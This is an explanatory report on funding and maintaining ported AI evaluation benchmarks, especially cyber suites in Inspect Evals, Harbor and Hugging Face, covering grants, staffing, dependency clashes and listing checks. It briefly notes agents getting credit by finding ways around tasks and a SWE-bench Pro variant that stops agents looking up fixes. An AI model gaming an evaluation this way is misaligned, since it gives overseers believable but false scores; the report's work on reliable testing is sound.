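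Arcadia asked for another $50,000 on Manifund, a website where individual grant-makers give away budgets entrusted to them. The money would bring the total to £90,000 and pay for about three full-time staff. Without it, Arcadia expected that either reviews and bug fixes would nearly stop or it would lose much of the management that directed the engineers and dealt with users.

The staffing figures don't rise in proportion to the funding. The first £53,000 paid for 1.2 staff, while the next £37,000 or so would pay for another 1.8. Fixed costs, tax or a different way of counting managers could explain this, but outsiders can't check because Arcadia kept some budget details private.

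The appeal reached its target. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, gave $10,000, and Neel Nanda, who studies how models work internally, gave the last $20,000. The other $20,000 came from other donors. Hobbhahn had seen some evaluations competently ported and others much improved. His organisation also benefits from the work because it builds its evaluations in Inspect. Nanda said evaluations weren't his field, and he relied partly on the endorsements. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested support of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

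The lower end of Hobbhahn's range matches Arcadia's budget. At £90,000 a quarter, a year of full staffing would cost £360,000 (roughly $490,000 at the exchange rate implied by the appeal), or about £4,000 for each of the 90 or so evaluations then in the repository. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on model runs for a single study of Harbor, so the upkeep isn't expensive by the standards of the field, though it is still a lot for individual donors to give every year.

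Cyber ports probably cost more than the average port, because someone has to maintain the containers as well as the code. They also need larger machines. The maintainers recommend about 35 GB of free disk space for the package, plus at least 65 GB for evaluations with their own container files, such as Cybench. Some of the DeepMind-derived evaluations need up to 32 GB of memory.

### Would one large funder solve the problem?

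Arcadia was short of staff in 2025 because its main customer had less to spend. A large grant would have prevented the shortfall but could leave the project just as dependent on a single payer. Arcadia's main customer may not be secure either. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) warns that political support for the UK's AI safety work, including the Institute, has weakened under the current government. Founders Pledge was explaining a grant to defend that work, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

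Arcadia wanted several sources of funding, and the institutes that use the ports are obvious candidates. But because the ports are free, any repair the British institute pays for also benefits the American one, so each can wait for the other to pay. A joint contract would avoid this, and a few hundred thousand pounds split between several governments would be a small sum for each.

Private funders can also pay for shared work, but they may prefer to fund new tests. Founders Pledge, which directs donors' money to charities, spent $763,000 on three evaluation grants in the first half of 2026. Of this, $700,000 went to new work on whether models manipulate people, including $200,000 to Apart Research for tests to help the EU AI Office rather than for maintaining 3CB. The other $63,000, about 8% of the total, went to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard of comparable results.

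This funding came from one funder, Founders Pledge, over six months, and was made with August in mind, when the EU AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers. The EvalEval coalition's work also supports existing benchmarks. CAISI has adopted the coalition's data format, and *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) reports on its work with UK AISI. But a common format for results doesn't repair a broken container, so someone still has to pay for maintenance.

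### What eight government users asked for

Before the appeal, six staff members from the British institute and two from CAISI sent Arcadia Impact detailed feedback. Arcadia had also interviewed more than a dozen researchers and engineers in June 2025, including people at Apollo, Epoch AI, Oxford and Cambridge. It grouped the complaints under quality, configurability, reliability and scale.

The main complaint about quality was that users didn't trust the ports enough to use them unchecked. Some ports crashed, while others ran to the end with a badly configured tool or gave credit to an agent that had found a way around the task. A crash is easy to notice, but the other two faults produce a believable score. Government testers may use that score to judge an unreleased model, so it made sense for them to check the port first, but different offices wasted effort by repeating the same checks.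 A public record of who had checked which version, and what they found, would have saved some of this work.

Users also wanted to change a port's scorer, agent or sandbox without editing its source code. Editing the code can introduce bugs, and it leaves each institute with a private copy that misses later fixes. The Cybench port added a choice of sandboxes in June 2026, which is the kind of option users wanted, although each new option is another setting to report with each score.

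The reliability complaints were about software that the ports depend on. Some evaluations stopped working when a Hugging Face library moved to version 4.0.0. Other changes can make an evaluation behave differently without anyone noticing, which is worse for a tester comparing this month's model with last month's.

Staff running large tests needed to run hundreds of copies of a task in parallel, and struggled to coordinate them and handle errors. Some also asked for more agent tests that don't need a sandbox. Those would be easier to run at scale, but they couldn't replace a hacking suite because its tasks require the agent to attack a real system.

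Eight people can't represent every user, and Arcadia summarised their comments while asking for money to address them. The complaints also weren't specific to cyber suites. However, Arcadia was reporting faults in its own product, and later corrections support the users' caution. One of those corrections invalidated the CyberGym port's earlier results.

### Why the original authors seldom do this work

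A university group needs its benchmark to work well enough to support a paper. The authors can run it on their own machines, with their own agent and a known set of models, and work around any faults. A government institute may need to run the same benchmark at short notice on an unreleased model, using hundreds of machines and a different agent. Arcadia Impact argues that the authors didn't plan for such uses and have too little incentive to spend time on testing and good engineering.

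Abbas and colleagues found incomplete descriptions in papers and bugs in the original implementations, which add to the work. They concluded that organisations couldn't solve these problems alone, and called for sustained, coordinated funding. Arcadia employed all three, so they had an interest in that conclusion, but the history of the cyber suites supports it. Several research groups separately repaired or cut down InterCode-CTF, and others did the same with NYU CTF Bench.

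Maintenance also produces little that a researcher can publish, though it keeps old benchmarks usable. Between 25 September and 23 November 2026, for example, the Inspect Evals package went from version 0.22.0 to 0.30.0. According to the two package listings, from UK AISI and the UK AI Security Institute, the maintainers raised the minimum version of Inspect from 0.3.261 to 0.3.285. They also added support for Python 3.14 for every evaluation except one, which needs a library that the package installs only on older versions of Python.

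Some authors do stay involved. The CVE-Bench team repaired its own grading program, and those repairs became the worked example in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist paper, so in this case maintenance helped produce a publication. That fits Arcadia's point about incentives and suggests that journals and conferences could encourage more upkeep by giving credit for it.

The Cybench team at Stanford has kept a useful public leaderboard, but it can gain new scores even if nobody repairs the benchmark's tasks. The team also can't be expected to test every change that another organisation makes to its port of Cybench.

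The Inspect Evals Register lets authors take part without maintaining the port. They can be listed as maintainers of an evaluation, and Inspect Evals then notifies them before accepting a change to its listing, so they can spot a mistaken description or an unsuitable version. The arrangement doesn't pay them or guarantee a reply.

### Paying one developer at a time

Individual grants have also paid for work on Inspect. Anthony Duong, who already maintained other open-source tools for AI safety, proposed to spend a few months adding features and porting benchmarks. Hobbhahn gave him $10,000, then another $10,000 after the first month went well, while Duong looked for longer-term funding.

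Duong worked on the project for seven months instead of the planned two. The last five were unpaid, and he then asked for a third $10,000 grant. He had estimated that replacing his industry salary would cost about $15,000 a month. The first two grants averaged less than $3,000 a month over the seven months.

In that time the maintainers accepted 56 of his code changes, 28 of them in Inspect and 25 in Inspect Evals. He worked on features such as container set-up files and wrote an adapter that lets Inspect run evaluations made for Harbor. Meridian Labs built its own Harbor package on his work. That package should let an evaluator run one Inspect agent on both the Inspect and Harbor ports of CyberGym.

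The number of accepted changes is a poor measure of their value, since a change can be anything from a one-line correction to a major feature. Still, Meridian's decision to build on Duong's code shows that at least some of it was important, and the grants were cheap for what they produced. But the arrangement lasted only because Duong was willing and able to work without pay. If he had taken another job after two months, users would have lost a developer who knew the code.

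Arcadia's staffing was fragile for similar reasons. Of the four engineers it listed alongside its technical lead, one also had a senior job at a bank, one was completing an honours degree and one was contracting for Anthropic. Part-time staff let a small budget cover several kinds of expertise, but they have less time to fix an urgent fault during a government test.

### Who may change the code now

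Inspect Evals once depended on submissions from anyone willing to help. In May 2026 it stopped accepting new ports as code but, according to its contributor guide, still welcomed repairs and updates to existing ones. By 25 September, the maintainers had restricted code changes to people they had approved. Anyone else who finds a fault must now report it and upload logs that demonstrate it.

The maintainers say they will use the logs to judge how serious a fault is and what caused it. They have also closed code submissions to most users. Reviewing changes took up much of Arcadia's time in 2025, and having fewer, known contributors would reduce that workload. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes other projects that accept contributions by invitation only, and one system in which trusted members must vouch for newcomers.

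AI-written code may be another reason, although the maintainers haven't said so. A coding agent can produce a plausible repair in minutes, but a person still has to decide whether it changes the test. In its contributor guide, Inspect Evals encourages people to use such agents, provided a human reviews and tests the code before submission. It also asks contributors to answer human reviewers themselves, not through an AI. The maintainers use AI for a first check of each submission, and Jay wrote that work on agents had taken up most of one quarter. If those tools become good enough, reviews will take less work and the restriction may no longer be needed.

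When a fault affects scores, logs are often more useful than a proposed fix, because they show what the agent did and maintainers can look for the cause before anyone changes the code. But the people best placed to find faults in ported cyber benchmarks may be unable to share their logs. A government institute testing an unreleased model would probably have to keep them private, and the logs could also contain flags or working attacks. These users need a way to report a fault with a small example that leaves out the model's output, such as a solution script that should pass but fails.

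The restriction could also make it harder to find future maintainers. Matt Fisher joined Arcadia's taskforce as a volunteer in July 2024 and became its main senior engineer on contract six months later. Someone like him could still ask for approval, but the notice in the package listing doesn't explain how to get it. A clear approval process that starts with small repairs would let the maintainers limit their workload without losing people who might later take over the work.

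## Where should the code of a ported benchmark live?

The code of a port can live in a central repository, in its author's own repository, or in another framework's collection. The choice affects who can fix faults and what happens if the author loses interest. Until May 2026, Inspect Evals kept all its ports in one package. Its maintainers now ask authors to keep new ports in outside repositories, which they list in an index called the Register. Harbor has its own collection, and a package called Inspect Harbor runs those tasks inside Inspect.

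### Why one package stopped working

By May 2026, the central repository held more than 120 implementations and more than 200 tasks. The Inspect Evals maintainers concluded that they could not keep up quality and compatibility in a single package, and attributed this to two conflicts.

One conflict was between stability and ease of use. Pinning each port's library versions would keep its results stable, but ports installed in one Python environment share their libraries. If one port needs version 3 of a library and another needs version 4, users can't install both ports in that environment.

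The number of possible clashes also grows faster than the number of ports. Among n ports, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could need incompatible versions. That is about 4,000 pairs for the 90 or so evaluations of September 2025, and 7,140 for 120. Most pairs probably never clash, but each update to a shared library can cause a new problem.

Giving each port its own environment avoids this. For example, Inspect Evals' *CVEBench* describes how to run CVE-Bench, which has heavy dependencies, in an isolated Python environment that the software builds on the first run and reuses afterwards. The maintainers thought such solutions were still less convenient than a single installation.

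The other conflict was between quality and accessibility. Users wanted reliable ports, and the maintainers saw no easy way to guarantee that without thorough checks. But requiring those checks for every submission made contributing too much work. Under its contribution guide, Inspect Evals also generally refused an individual's evaluation if it had not been published or adopted elsewhere, so an independent researcher with a new hacking suite might have struggled to get it accepted.

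A central copy can also fall behind the original. According to Inspect Evals' *CVEBench*, the port began as a branch of the authors' repository at one commit, and the porters added Kubernetes support. The authors have since changed their code, so users should check whether the port has the grading repairs from version 2.0 before they compare scores. They should also check the sandbox setting, because the port uses Kubernetes by default and only some of the 40 vulnerabilities run there.

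### How an author lists a benchmark

Since 8 May 2026, an author who wants a new evaluation to appear in the Inspect Evals documentation has had to use the Register. The user guide from Inspect Evals describes these steps:

1. The author puts the working evaluation in a public GitHub repository.
2. The author copies an example file, `eval.yaml`, into a new folder in the Register and fills it in. The file gives the title, a description, the repository's address, the location of each task and the full 40-character identifier of one commit. It can also name maintainers and report scores.
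3. The author runs a script that checks the file and writes the listing page from it.
4. The author submits the file as a proposed change. Automated checks run, and a reviewer contacts any named maintainers before accepting it.

An author can also ask for a listing by opening an issue on GitHub. That may be easier now that the maintainers accept code changes only from people they have approved.

According to the maintainers' explanation of the Register, the outside repository must list Inspect as a dependency, mark each task with Inspect's `@task` label, contain a `pyproject.toml` file so that standard tools can install it, and pin its external assets. The user guide leaves out the last requirement, and none of the checks it describes covers pinning. A listing for a hacking suite could therefore point to a fixed commit even though the suite uses container images that can change.

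| Check | What it covers | Can it stop a listing? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | File format, public repository, valid commit, unused names, no more than ten new listings at once | Yes, until the author fixes the problem |
| Review by Claude | Whether the tasks exist and have a dataset and scorer, whether the description is accurate, and whether the code looks safe | Yes, unless a maintainer waives it |
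| Similar names | Possible duplicates of existing evaluations | No |
| Quality standards | Scope, validity, scoring and versioning | No |

The maintainers plan to publish how well each evaluation meets the quality standards, so users can decide how much they care. No check that can block a listing requires anyone to solve a task, so a hacking suite whose target server never starts could still be listed. The maintainers are considering minimum standards for the Register, which would catch more faults but also bring back some of the work the Register was meant to remove.

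The safety review looks for code that mines cryptocurrency, steals passwords or runs arbitrary shell commands, and for tasks that run a model's code directly on the user's computer. Hacking suites are hard to review because they contain working attacks by design. The reviewer may block a sound suite, and a maintainer then has to decide whether to waive the block. Malicious code may also be harder to spot among legitimate exploits.

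Claude reviews an update only if it changes something important, such as the commit or the description. It does not review updates that change only the reported scores, so readers should treat those scores as the submitter's own.

### Running a listed benchmark

A listing for a word game shows what the user has to do. Inspect Evals' *Hangman Bench* warns that the code is external and advises users to review it before running it. The user copies the repository with `git clone`, switches to the listed commit with `git checkout`, and installs the dependencies with `uv sync`. Then this command starts the test:

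`uv run inspect eval src/hangman_bench/hangman.py@hangman --model openai/gpt-5-nano`

This takes a few more steps than installing Inspect Evals and running a port by name. An evaluator with ten listed suites would have to maintain ten folders and ten environments, but an update to one suite could not break the others. All ten would still work with the same Inspect agents and produce the same kind of log.

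Pinning the commit also protects users from unexpected changes. If the author changes the scorer, the listing keeps pointing to the old code until someone submits a new commit. According to the maintainers, the pin shows users that the submitter has "vouched for the eval at that particular commit". The drawback is that when the author fixes a fault, the listing still points users to the faulty version until someone updates it.

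The guide has no procedure for an author who stops replying. The pinned code stays available as long as the repository does, but the check that the repository is public runs only when someone changes the listing. If an author deleted the repository, nobody might notice until a user's download failed. If the licence allowed it, another developer could keep a copy, repair it and propose a listing that points to that copy.

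It is unclear how many cyber suites are on the Register. Of the 14 cyber entries in UK AISI's index, 13 belong to the Inspect Evals package and one to Inspect Harbor. None is a Register listing, but the index also omits Hangman Bench, which is on the Register, so it may omit cyber suites too. The ExploitBench port is an obvious candidate because Generality Labs keeps it in a separate repository, but its documentation doesn't mention a listing.

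### The precedent from Helm

The maintainers compare their decision with the history of Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes. Helm's packages, called charts, used to sit in one repository, which grew too large to sustain. Chart authors then moved their code to separate repositories, and a site called Artifact Hub helps users find it. The maintainers also cite the Terraform Registry and Docker Official Images as projects that dealt with similar problems.

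Helm is a good precedent for the problem of size but a weaker one for quality, because users usually notice when a chart fails to install software but often miss faults in a benchmark.

### Harbor and duplicate ports

Shi and colleagues took a more centralized approach with Harbor. The team reviews and tests the ports, which it calls adapters, and also publishes them together and can repair them later.

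Harbor may have fewer library conflicts than Inspect Evals did. Each Harbor task consists of an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution, so the environment can hold much of the software the task needs. The tradeoff between quality and accessibility remains, because every new adapter gives reviewers more work.

Inspect Harbor, which UK AISI lists as a Meridian Labs package, brings Harbor tasks into Inspect. A fault in a run could come from the original benchmark, the Harbor port or Inspect Harbor itself, so the user may have to work out which of three groups to report it to.

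A benchmark can now appear in Inspect twice. UK AISI's index has at least ten such pairs, mostly in coding and general agent tasks, and the two versions often differ in size. Frontier-CS has 238 tasks in Inspect Evals but 172 in Inspect Harbor, which leaves out the 66 research problems. Inspect Harbor also has two versions of SWE-bench Pro. Both have 731 tasks, but one blocks GitHub and hides the project's history so that agents can't look up the fix. Anyone reporting a score from either version needs to give the port's full name, because "SWE-bench Pro in Inspect" could mean a test with or without those protections.

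No cyber suite appears twice in the index. The Inspect Harbor entry, BinaryAudit, has no counterpart in Inspect Evals. CyberGym has ports in both Inspect Evals and Harbor, but the index lists only the Inspect Evals port. The two can be compared inside Inspect only if Inspect Harbor can load the Harbor version, which needs to be checked first.

Duplicates are most useful for finding faults when the documentation of each port mentions the other and explains the differences.

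### Hugging Face's specification

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, separates the description of a test from its results. In February 2026, it announced that the owner of a dataset could register it as a benchmark by adding a file, in a format based on Inspect's, that defines how to run the benchmark (*Community Evals*, 2026). Anyone can then submit a score for any model, with a link to a paper or an Inspect log as evidence, and the benchmark's page collects the scores in a leaderboard.

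Three different files are named `eval.yaml`. Hugging Face's describes how to run a benchmark, the one for a Register listing points to code elsewhere, and the one that defines a task in Inspect Cyber contains the prompts and the flag.

Hugging Face started with a shortlist of four benchmarks, and the three it named as already live, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, are sets of questions. A hacking suite would be harder to handle this way because it also needs working servers, which somebody would still have to maintain. The scores also need care because Hugging Face gives a badge to results it has verified as reproducible but shows other people's submissions without one, and a model's developer can hide results.

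### Who is responsible under each arrangement

| Arrangement | Who repairs a fault | If the author leaves | Who vouches for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Inspect Evals package | Its approved maintainers | The maintainers still have the code | The maintainers, who reviewed each port before accepting it |
| Register | The author, after which someone updates the listing | The old commit works while the repository is online | The person who submitted the commit |
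| Harbor | Adapter contributors and the Harbor team | The team still has the code | The team, through code review and parity tests |
| Hugging Face | Whoever controls the benchmark's dataset | Users can still submit scores, but the test may go out of date | Hugging Face, for results with a verified badge |

The Register covers only new submissions. The 13 cyber suites already in the central package stay there and work as before, so government institutes that use them don't have to change anything yet.

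### Should authors take the work back?

The best reason to return responsibility to authors is that they know what each task is supposed to test. If the Register listed the CVE-Bench authors' own repository, users could get each fix to the grading program by moving to a newer commit, without waiting for someone to copy it into the central package. The authors would need a new name for the listing, however, because the Register rejects names that an existing evaluation already uses.

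Some authors are willing to do this work. RExBench is a benchmark about extending AI research, and according to UK AISI's index, its co-author Nicholas Edwards wrote the Harbor port himself. A sponsor paid for the model runs in the parity test. On one of the test's two tasks, the agent succeeded in all three runs of the port and in two of three runs of the original. Three runs of each version are too few to show that the scores agree, even when an author wrote the port.

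Smaller, separate packages also let more people contribute. Authors no longer have to wait for a long review, and the maintainers can spend their time on the ports they already have.

On the other hand, many benchmarks end up in a shared repository because their authors stopped maintaining them. In 2025, Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* asked for funding, arguing that users would otherwise depend on "unmaintained research code from individual repos". In a comment on Hugging Face's announcement, a member of the team behind ACPBench, a planning benchmark, wrote that many valuable benchmarks fade because their contributors can't keep maintaining the leaderboards.

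A central team can also make the same fix in every port that needs it, as the maintainers of Inspect Evals did when they corrected the submission limits in two ports. If those ports had been in separate repositories, two authors would each have had to learn of the mistake and fix it. Every author would also have to check whether updates to Inspect had broken their port. A government tester who needed an urgent fix would depend on the author being available that day.

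It is too early to tell how well authors will maintain their own code. The Register is only about seven months old, and the clearest examples of code in outside repositories come from people close to Inspect Evals. Generality Labs maintains both the central package and the ExploitBench port. Hangman Bench is under the GitHub account MattFisher, which presumably belongs to the engineer who worked on Inspect Evals for Arcadia. Neither example shows whether a university group will still answer bug reports two years after its paper comes out.

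The Register is a reasonable default for new suites, which might otherwise not be listed at all. For the few cyber suites that governments use to judge unreleased models, it would be safer to have a paid maintainer who can change the code when the author is away. The maintainer could work in the author's repository, so users would not need a separate copy. The Register already has a field for maintainers, and requiring a second name there for heavily used suites would be an easy first step.
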